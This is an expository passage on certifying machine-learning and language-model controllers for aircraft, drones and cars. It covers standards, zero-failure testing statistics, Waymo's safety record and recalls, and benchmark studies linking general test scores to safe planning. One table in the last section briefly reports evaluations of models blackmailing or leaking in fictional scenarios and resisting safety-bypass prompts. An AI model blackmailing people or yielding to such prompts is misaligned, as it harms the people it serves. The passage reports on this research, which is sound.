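Aviation's software standards rely on traceable requirements and structural tests, which suit neural networks as badly in aircraft as in industrial plants. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case counts as exercising the whole network.

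EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. The applicant must supply evidence on several points.

- **Operational domain.** The applicant states the conditions in which the system should work, first for the whole system and then in finer detail for the AI component. For the power-line drone, these might include wind, light, terrain, types of pylon and the wording of requests.
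- **Representative data.** The training, validation and test data must cover that domain without critical gaps or bias, and the applicant must document where they came from and how people labelled them.
- **Generalisation.** The applicant must show how well the model performs on cases it did not see in training, with a quantified bound. Such a bound states, for example, that with 99% confidence the error rate in the domain exceeds the measured rate by no more than a given margin.
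- **Robustness.** Performance must hold up under noise, small changes to the input and unusual or adverse conditions.
- **Monitoring.** After deployment, the operator records data and looks for declining performance, changes in the inputs and unexpected behaviour.

Two further requirements apply to resource-saving methods. The applicant must document every transformation, such as quantisation, between the trained model and the version that runs in operation, and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. Any later change to the computer or software that runs the model, such as a move to a smaller board, requires an analysis of which evidence to reassess.

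The depth of this work depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which reflects how severe the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the developer trained the model offline on labelled examples. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 goes somewhat further by including language models in its scope and cautiously allowing off-the-shelf models, within strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. It would also let applicants lower the required assurance level by one step if they can show that the AI makes the operation safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

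It is still unclear how an applicant should use a description of the domain to produce evidence about a network. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds EASA's guidance limited on this point. This is harder for a general-purpose language model because its input is open-ended and its training data is undisclosed. An operator could narrow the domain by accepting only a fixed set of requests, but would still lack records of how the model learned its behavior.

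The FAA is doing the opposite and learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. One early case was a small neural network from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function rated DAL D, meaning that a bad recommendation would do little harm, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough. The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but this one had a single narrow task and its maker held all the training data.

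### ED-324/ARP6983 and large pretrained models

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is drafting the industry standard for this kind of evidence. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A companion study of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

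SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers airborne equipment, with or without a crew, and air traffic systems, but not cybersecurity or human factors. The model must not change after deployment, and its developers must have trained it offline by supervised learning. Applicants cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives the function a level higher than DAL C.

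The presentation does not mention large pretrained models, but most would fit the standard badly because of how they are trained. A language model with frozen weights does meet the condition that it must not change in operation. But developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which is supervised learning only in a loose sense, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue. The standard's data-quality requirements are also written for applicants who can inspect the training data. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on labelled flight data does not solve these problems, since most of what the model does still comes from the earlier training. A small network trained from scratch on documented data fits much better.

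### When a tool needs no qualification

A model may also be used before the flight, for example to draft a mission plan or a maintenance schedule. EASA proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, EASA proposes that they qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. The argument for letting language models draft PLC code is similar.

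Checking a mission plan against altitude limits and no-fly zones does not fully verify it if the plan could still send the drone to the wrong site or leave it too little battery to return. A second call to the same model is hardly an independent check, because it may well repeat the first call's mistake.

Output gating does not satisfy the principle either. If a gate passes 70% of outputs without review and sends the rest to a person, that 70% goes unverified, because a high confidence score only predicts that an output is right. Unless something else checks the outputs that pass, the operator relies on both the model and the gate and would have to qualify both under EASA's principle.

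### Four standards for road vehicles

Four standards cover different parts of the safety of automated cars, and one example shows what each adds. A language model chooses a car's manoeuvres from a description of the scene. On a clear motorway, it makes the car brake hard, and the car behind runs into it.

If a memory fault corrupted the command, the event falls under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including software bugs. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and controllability by the people involved (C0 to C3). The worst combination, S3, E4 and C3, gives the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Each one-point drop in a rating lowers the level by one, down to ASIL A. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough. A severe hazard in everyday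 driving that a driver can easily correct (S3, E4, C1) is therefore ASIL B. In a car with the same electronics but nobody at the wheel, that hazard could be rated C3, which would make it ASIL D.

A car can also cause harm while working as designed, for example if its model mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The harm occurs when a triggering condition, such as a low sun, exposes an insufficiency in the design. Most wrong answers from a language model fall into this category rather than that of faults. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows of them. Developers try to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving or restricting the function, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving.

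ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI components. Developers turn a requirement on the vehicle, such as no hard braking without an obstacle, into measurable requirements on the model and its data. They then manage the datasets throughout their life, analyse how the model can fail, test it and monitor it in use. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

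UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety argument for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It requires an assurance case with claims, reasoning and evidence, which an independent assessor examines. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't set a required mileage or test. It also requires measurements after launch that would show if an assumption was wrong. For example, if the developer of the braking car had assumed that shadows cause at most one false stop per million kilometres, it would have to track that rate on the road.

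None of the four sets an acceptable error rate for a language model. The developer has to derive one from the hazards of the particular vehicle and justify it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation on automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulation for full autonomy. It has two versions. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global technical regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

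Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect around the end of January 2027. The global version does not bind US manufacturers unless the US government writes it into national rules, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as very unlikely.

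The regulation requires a manufacturer to:

- run an audited safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's life;
- describe the operational design domain, including places, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic;
- submit a safety case (the road sector's usual term for an assurance case) showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk;
- test by simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
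- monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities;
- equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the draft that Sidley analysed sets no numerical threshold for this. It requires, for instance, that the system's driving not cause a collision, and it leaves the choice of technology open. A minute in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. In November they issued guidance on evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as covering both versions.

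This flexibility makes manufacturers harder to compare than a fixed test would. But a developer could tune a system to pass a fixed test, and no short list of tests covers open traffic. A safety case can address the actual vehicle and its roads, but its value depends on how competent and critical the assessor is. The European Union already combines the two approaches for fully automated vehicles. It sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Its rules also give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

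### Evidence for a stated use, domain and configuration

Aviation and road rules differ in their numerical requirements and in who checks the work, but both tie evidence to a particular use, domain and version of the system. The utility's authorisation for flights along the power line does not cover flights over the town, and a safety case for dry motorways does not cover snow. Data from a model that advises a driver do not show that the model can drive the vehicle itself.

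Suppose the utility now quantises its planner from 16 bits to 4 so that it fits on the drone. Its evidence about the airframe, the population below and an independent geofence remains valid, provided that the new computer does not affect them. But it needs new evidence about the planner's behaviour, and an unchanged MMLU score does not provide it. That evidence has to come from the 4-bit version running on the drone's own computer, with requests and conditions from the stated domain.

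Adding a gate also creates a new configuration, and it changes the drone's behavior as well as which errors get through. If the planner issues a command every three seconds and the gate withholds 5% of commands, the drone goes to its fallback about once a minute. A fallback that the utility had assessed as a rare emergency measure would become routine, and the utility would need evidence that the drone can hover, wait or turn back that often without running out of battery or getting in the way of other aircraft.

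## How much testing or operation a failure-rate claim needs

Once a developer has specified the system, its operational domain and the failure rate it must stay below, they can use simple statistics to calculate the least testing that could support a claim that the system meets that limit. This minimum assumes that no failures occur during the test.

### The limit from a test without failures

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of p. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which only 5% of such tests would come out clean:

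1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 100 trials. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 4.6/n. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

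For equipment that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The same steps then give λ ≈ 3/t. The table applies both versions to targets from earlier sections.

| Target | Limit | Clean testing needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 shutdown, rarely needed | 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| SIL 3 shutdown, rarely needed | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
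| Drone operation at SAIL III | 1 loss of control in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| SIL 1 function in continuous use | 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| EU indicative target for automated vehicles | 1 death in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 function in continuous use | 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

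Engineers can test the targets at the top directly. The high-level switch on the solvent tank, which is allowed to fail once in 300 demands, would need 900 trials without a failure, and a rig that fills and empties a small tank could finish them in a few days. Hours from identical copies can be added together, so 100 controllers running side by side would reach 300,000 hours in about four months. The last two targets need thousands of copies running for years, so the evidence comes from operation, after people have already been exposed to the risk.

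### What a perfect MMLU score would show

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions. If a model answered all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be 3/14,042, or about one error in 4,700 questions. If the same model sent a drone a new command every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, and each command were as likely to be wrong as an answer, the limit would be 0.26 wrong commands an hour, or about one every four hours. SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour in continuous use. The model's limit is about 26,000 times higher, and lowering it to the SIL 1 rate would take 360 million questions answered without an error.

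Real scores fall further short. The quantised Llama model scored 61.8% on MMLU. By the same conversion, its 38.2% error rate would mean 458 wrong commands an hour.

The result depends heavily on the decision rate. At one decision a day, the perfect score gives 0.0000089 failures an hour, just inside SIL 1. If a plant needed the model at most once a year, the 0.00021 would count as a probability of failure on demand and fall in the SIL 3 band. Passing exams in law and chemistry doesn't justify giving a model a shutdown function, so the conversion must rest on at least one false assumption.

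The worst assumption is that the test questions come from the same distribution as the demands the system will meet. MMLU contains no control tasks, so even a perfect score on it puts no upper limit on a model's error rate in those tasks.

The conversion also assumes that each decision is an independent trial. That is roughly true of exam questions, but not of commands issued three seconds apart, because the scene barely changes between them. A model that mistakes a shadow for a landing pad will probably do so again on the next command, so errors come in bursts. There may be fewer separate incidents than the multiplication suggests, but each one lasts longer. An hour of flight also contains far fewer than 1,200 independent tests.

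The assumption that all errors are equally severe also fails, because MMLU scores count every mistake while a SIL covers only dangerous failures. The conversion could be too harsh or too lenient depending on the share of errors that are dangerous, and MMLU cannot measure that share.

A model's error count on the MMLU benchmark is itself doubtful. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error, so a model would have to reproduce the answer key's mistakes to get a perfect score. The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training and memorised the answers.

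### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

The same arithmetic was a problem for conventional software long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines a typical aviation requirement, that software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A program that reads its inputs 10 times a second handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, the first failure would take on average 1.14 million years to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

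Fixing each bug and projecting the trend in the failure rate can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The program would reach the target after 23 fixes if the trend continued, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

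*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion. A rational observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe before the test that the system meets that requirement.

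Long debugging brings diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one command and control system, reaching the 130th failure took almost 12 times as much testing time as reaching the 40th, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

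Voting between several programs can reduce failures, but Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the programs failing independently. If three versions of a program are each wrong once in a million runs, vote once a second and fail independently, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours. If they share their mistakes, the rate could be as high as about once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models trained on much the same text probably share even more of their errors.

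### Ways to support a stronger claim

Both papers argue that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, not that such rates are impossible to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a numerical limit, because what an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

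Evidence from outside the test, such as a sound development process, can also support the claim, but it adds less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

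Combining such evidence with a test normally requires a complete prior distribution, a statement of how likely every possible failure rate is, and nobody can justify one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and colleagues helped to develop, asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. The method then assumes the worst distribution that is consistent with this statement. Here, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a single failure probability q, so after n clean trials the chance of failure on the next trial is

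0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

The most pessimistic value of q makes this about 0.04/n. An observer with no prior opinion would get about 1/n, so the 90% confidence has the same effect as about 25 times as much testing. This could help a great deal with a geofence or a level switch, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. It does little for a language model, because nobody can be 90% confident that a model never errs while it visibly makes mistakes. The assessor could instead start from 90% confidence in some low, non-zero rate, but the method would then never support a lower rate.

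A designer can also add a separate safeguard so that the model doesn't need such a low failure rate. Suppose a model sends a drone towards the edge of its permitted area less than once in 10 flight hours, and a separate geofence fails to stop it less than once in 10,000 times. Together they allow fewer than one escape in 100,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 300,000 flight hours without an escape. Testing the two parts separately takes 30 flight hours and 30,000 geofence trials, all without a failure. (With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in both together is at least 90%.) Littlewood and Strigini favour such separation, and cite a UK nuclear guideline under which assessors never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

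As in the solvent tank example, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the model and the geofence rely on the same satellite position, one bad reading could mislead both. Testing is unlikely to rule this out, because two components that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of continuous testing.

Finally, tests can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be shown to meet the one-in-a-billion target in 1.3 years of testing, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight control is different because its inputs arrive many times a second. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that it was then uncertain whether the simulator and the software that judges the results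 could be trusted.

Simulated tests can also focus on dangerous situations. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously much more often than real traffic, then weighted each crash by how likely that behaviour is in real traffic. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weights are accurate only if the traffic data behind them is accurate, and the results leave out any hazard missing from the simulator.

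A language model is also slow to test. The 3-billion-parameter model takes 3.2 seconds per answer on a Jetson board, so 360 million decisions would take one board 36 years, or 100 boards about four months.

### RAND's estimate and Waymo's record

Cars offer the best chance to collect this kind of evidence in operation, because a large fleet covers far more distance than any test programme. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates the distances needed from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds,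 would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has come closest to that scale. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

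| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The fleet's 271 million miles almost equal RAND's first figure, but the fleet doesn't pass RAND's test because the test allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. At the national rate, the fleet's mileage would result in only about three deaths, so even a large difference from that rate would be hard to detect. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

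For the other outcomes, the company counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Other researchers can repeat the analysis from public data, and Waymo's own researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently for 56.7 million miles.

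Critics have several fair objections. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone, but it cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that found 90% fewer injury claims than for cars of model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison with human drivers also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities have almost no snow.

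These objections limit where the result applies, but they do not plausibly explain away a reduction of about 80%. On surface streets in these cities, the fleet has almost certainly had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have.

### What an average rate hides

Serious defects have occurred despite that average. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Another recall followed in June because cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA noted that Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure.

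The problem came back after freeway service resumed. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped all freeway driving, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record, 2026) describes two further recalls that month, for closed freeway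 lanes and for intersections where a person directs traffic.

None of this changes the crash table, which leaves out freeways and would not count an incursion without a crash. The regulator and the table can both be right, since a fleet can have a low crash rate over all its miles and still behave dangerously in a situation that makes up a tiny share of them. The reduction also varies by crash type. It was only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

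A rate per mile also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Unlike one driver's impairment, a software defect is present in every car that runs the same release, so an incident in California can be a good reason to stop cars in Miami. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at unlit traffic signals at about the same time, and the company suspended service in the city. If a thousand cars each stop once, the average rate is the same whether they stop on different days or within an hour, but the first is a nuisance and the second could block ambulances across a city.

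### What an update does to the record

Operators keep changing their software, so a long record usually combines many versions. Waymo's figures pool all of its releases. The company argues that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each release separately before deployment. Pooled figures are reasonable for estimating the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but they are much weaker evidence about the next release.

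Millions of miles of driving by Waymo's cars could not have revealed a school-bus defect that a later software update introduced. The cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, wrongly identified themselves as blocking it, and drove on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and found the first such event on 22 September. It knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions.

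Waymo's fix may not have been enough. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, is examining incidents with Austin school buses from January 2026, two months after Waymo finished updating its cars. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that only a long run without failures afterwards gives confidence in it.

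A change to a language model's weights is even harder to contain, because the same weights contribute to every answer.

Suppose a drone operator has logged 3,000 hours and 3.6 million decisions without losing control, enough for the SAIL III rate, and then quantises the drone's planner. The operator can replay the recorded inputs through the quantised planner much faster than flying the hours again. If every command is the same and arrives on time, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one differing command per 1,000 hours. The quantised planner's limit is then about two losses of control per 1,000 hours, one from the original record and one from the possible differing command. In practice, quantisation would probably change some commands. Someone would have to judge each of these, and the log doesn't record where the drone would have gone next.

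### Records for language models in control

No operator appears to have published a comparable record for a language model that controls drones, plant or cars. Such a record would need to include the number of hours or decisions, the number of failures and the model version. Siemens's customer count for its PLC-writing agent does not measure how often the agent fails. Ramos Silva and Burke's quadcopters flew in netted cages. Cai and colleagues' best landing system succeeded in 48 of 50 simulated attempts, so even in simulation its true failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Waymo's driving record cannot substitute for such a record, because it comes from a purpose-built driving system with its own sensors, maps and remote staff.

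Drone operators could build up flight hours fairly quickly. A hundred drones that each fly four hours a day would log the 3,000 hours for SAIL III in about eight days. They would log the 300,000 hours for SAIL V in just over two years, provided that nobody changed the model during that time.

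## Studies comparing general test scores with safe action

Reviewers now compare the strongest language models on tests harder than MMLU. A common one is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. In September 2026, the AI software company Vellum listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.0%, or about eight wrong answers, which was the highest published score at the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

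When models score close to the maximum on a test, the scoring method can affect the results more than the choice of model does. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

General test scores could be a useful sign of safety if models that score higher also act more safely, though even a perfect score would set no statistical limit on errors in control tasks. Nobody appears to have tested this link directly by comparing the same models' MMLU or GPQA scores with the harm they cause in a physical control task, but several studies come close.

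### Planning ability and danger in DESPITE

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested 23 language models as planners for robots. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks drawn from household-robot benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital records of injuries. A language model turned this material into formal planning problems, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks.

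In one example from the test, a person tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby.

1. The model receives the goal, the available actions and the facts of the scene, including that the child is near the table. Nothing tells it which actions are dangerous.
2. It writes a complete plan.
3. A conventional program runs the plan one action at a time. The plan is infeasible if an action cannot be carried out in the current state or if the goal is not reached.
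4. A hidden danger counter starts at zero and rises if an action meets a condition written for that task, such as placing the knife on a table with a child near it. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the counter is still zero.

Putting the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer are both feasible, but only shutting it in a drawer is safe. No language model judges the result, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

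Zhang and colleagues report three rates. Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks whose plan reaches the goal, and safety (S) is the share whose plan reaches it without danger. Safety intention (SI) is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they would work. To measure SI, the program supplies any missing precondition so that each action can run. The main results come from 1,044 of the harder tasks.

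| Model | F | S | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 51.4% | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

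Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.3% of its plans worked and were dangerous. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning planned almost as well and produced dangerous plans about one and a half times as often. A developer who looked only at feasibility would have considered these two models and GPT-5 equally good.

Across the 23 models, the safety rate S is close to the product of the other two rates, F × SI. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the product is 0.930 × 0.503 ≈ 46.8%, and the measured safety rate is 44.8%. A model can therefore reach a higher safety rate by making more plans that work or by avoiding more dangers.

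Larger models improve much more in feasibility than in safety intention. Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of 18 open models, with 3 to 671 billion parameters, against the logarithm of model size. With each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by only 4.5. If the last trend continued, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to avoid danger as often as GPT-5. Nobody will build a model that large, so the estimate mainly shows that increasing size alone is a very poor way to reach GPT-5's level.

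The product formula is less accurate in the middle of the range. For the large Llama model it gives 27.3%, while the measured rate is 21.6%. The published rates imply that about 64% of that model's failed plans avoided danger, compared with 41% of the plans that worked. A broken plan may avoid danger simply because it leaves out the dangerous step, so the safety intention score probably overstates weak planners' awareness of danger. That awareness may therefore grow somewhat faster with model size than the 4.5-point figure indicates. However, Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand, and their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger matched the automatic label for all of them.

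The safest planners were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all proprietary models that reason at length before answering. Their safety intention was 71–81%, compared with 38–57% for the open models. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. It raised DeepSeek's feasibility by 47.8 points but its safety intention by only about 10, and two Qwen models planned worse with it. The companies' published descriptions of their training are too general to show what caused the difference.

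The 28% figure comes from 1,044 tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose because a panel of seven models had found them difficult, so it doesn't estimate how often a robot would do something dangerous in ordinary use. They ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and today's models may well do better. None of the tasks involves a drone in flight, a PLC or a car. The results still show that models that plan almost perfectly can differ widely in how often their plans are dangerous.

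### Knowledge scores, task success and safety

DESPITE doesn't measure general knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, though for software agents rather than machines. They tested up to 22 models on 500 MMLU questions and all of GPQA Diamond, and combined the two scores. They compared how the models ranked on this combined score with how they ranked on three other tests, using a rank correlation that runs from +1 (same order) to 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). They later added newer models to the comparisons for the two safety tests.

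| Test | Correlation with MMLU/GPQA | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 | 20 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | 21 |
| The same, with newer models added | −0.16 | 40 |
| Resisting prompts designed to bypass safety training | +0.08 | 21 |
| The same, with newer models added | +0.34 | 41 |

The first row is evidence in favour of general tests, because models that know more also tend to finish more tasks, and a drone planner that cannot finish its task is useless. The safety rows show no comparable pattern. Both safety correlations changed by about a quarter of a point when the group of models roughly doubled, and neither change is statistically clear. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety also differed by company.

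Four models appear in both this study and DESPITE, which allows a rough comparison of knowledge with physical planning. Llama 3.3 70B scores higher than Llama 3.1 70B on GPQA (50.0% against 46.7%), but on DESPITE it has a lower safety intention (45.2% against 55.7%) and a lower safety rate (4.6% against 8.7%). One pair is too little to establish a trend, but it shows that a model with a higher knowledge score can produce more dangerous plans, even within the same model family.

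Results from a small group of models can easily be misleading. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models that operate smartphones. Each of the 700 test cases stops at a moment when the next tap matters, such as a payment page, and the model can take the safe action, take the unsafe action or do nothing relevant. Skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly (0.906) with taking a relevant action, safe or unsafe, but only weakly (0.239) with choosing the safe one when the model did act. The paper concludes that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

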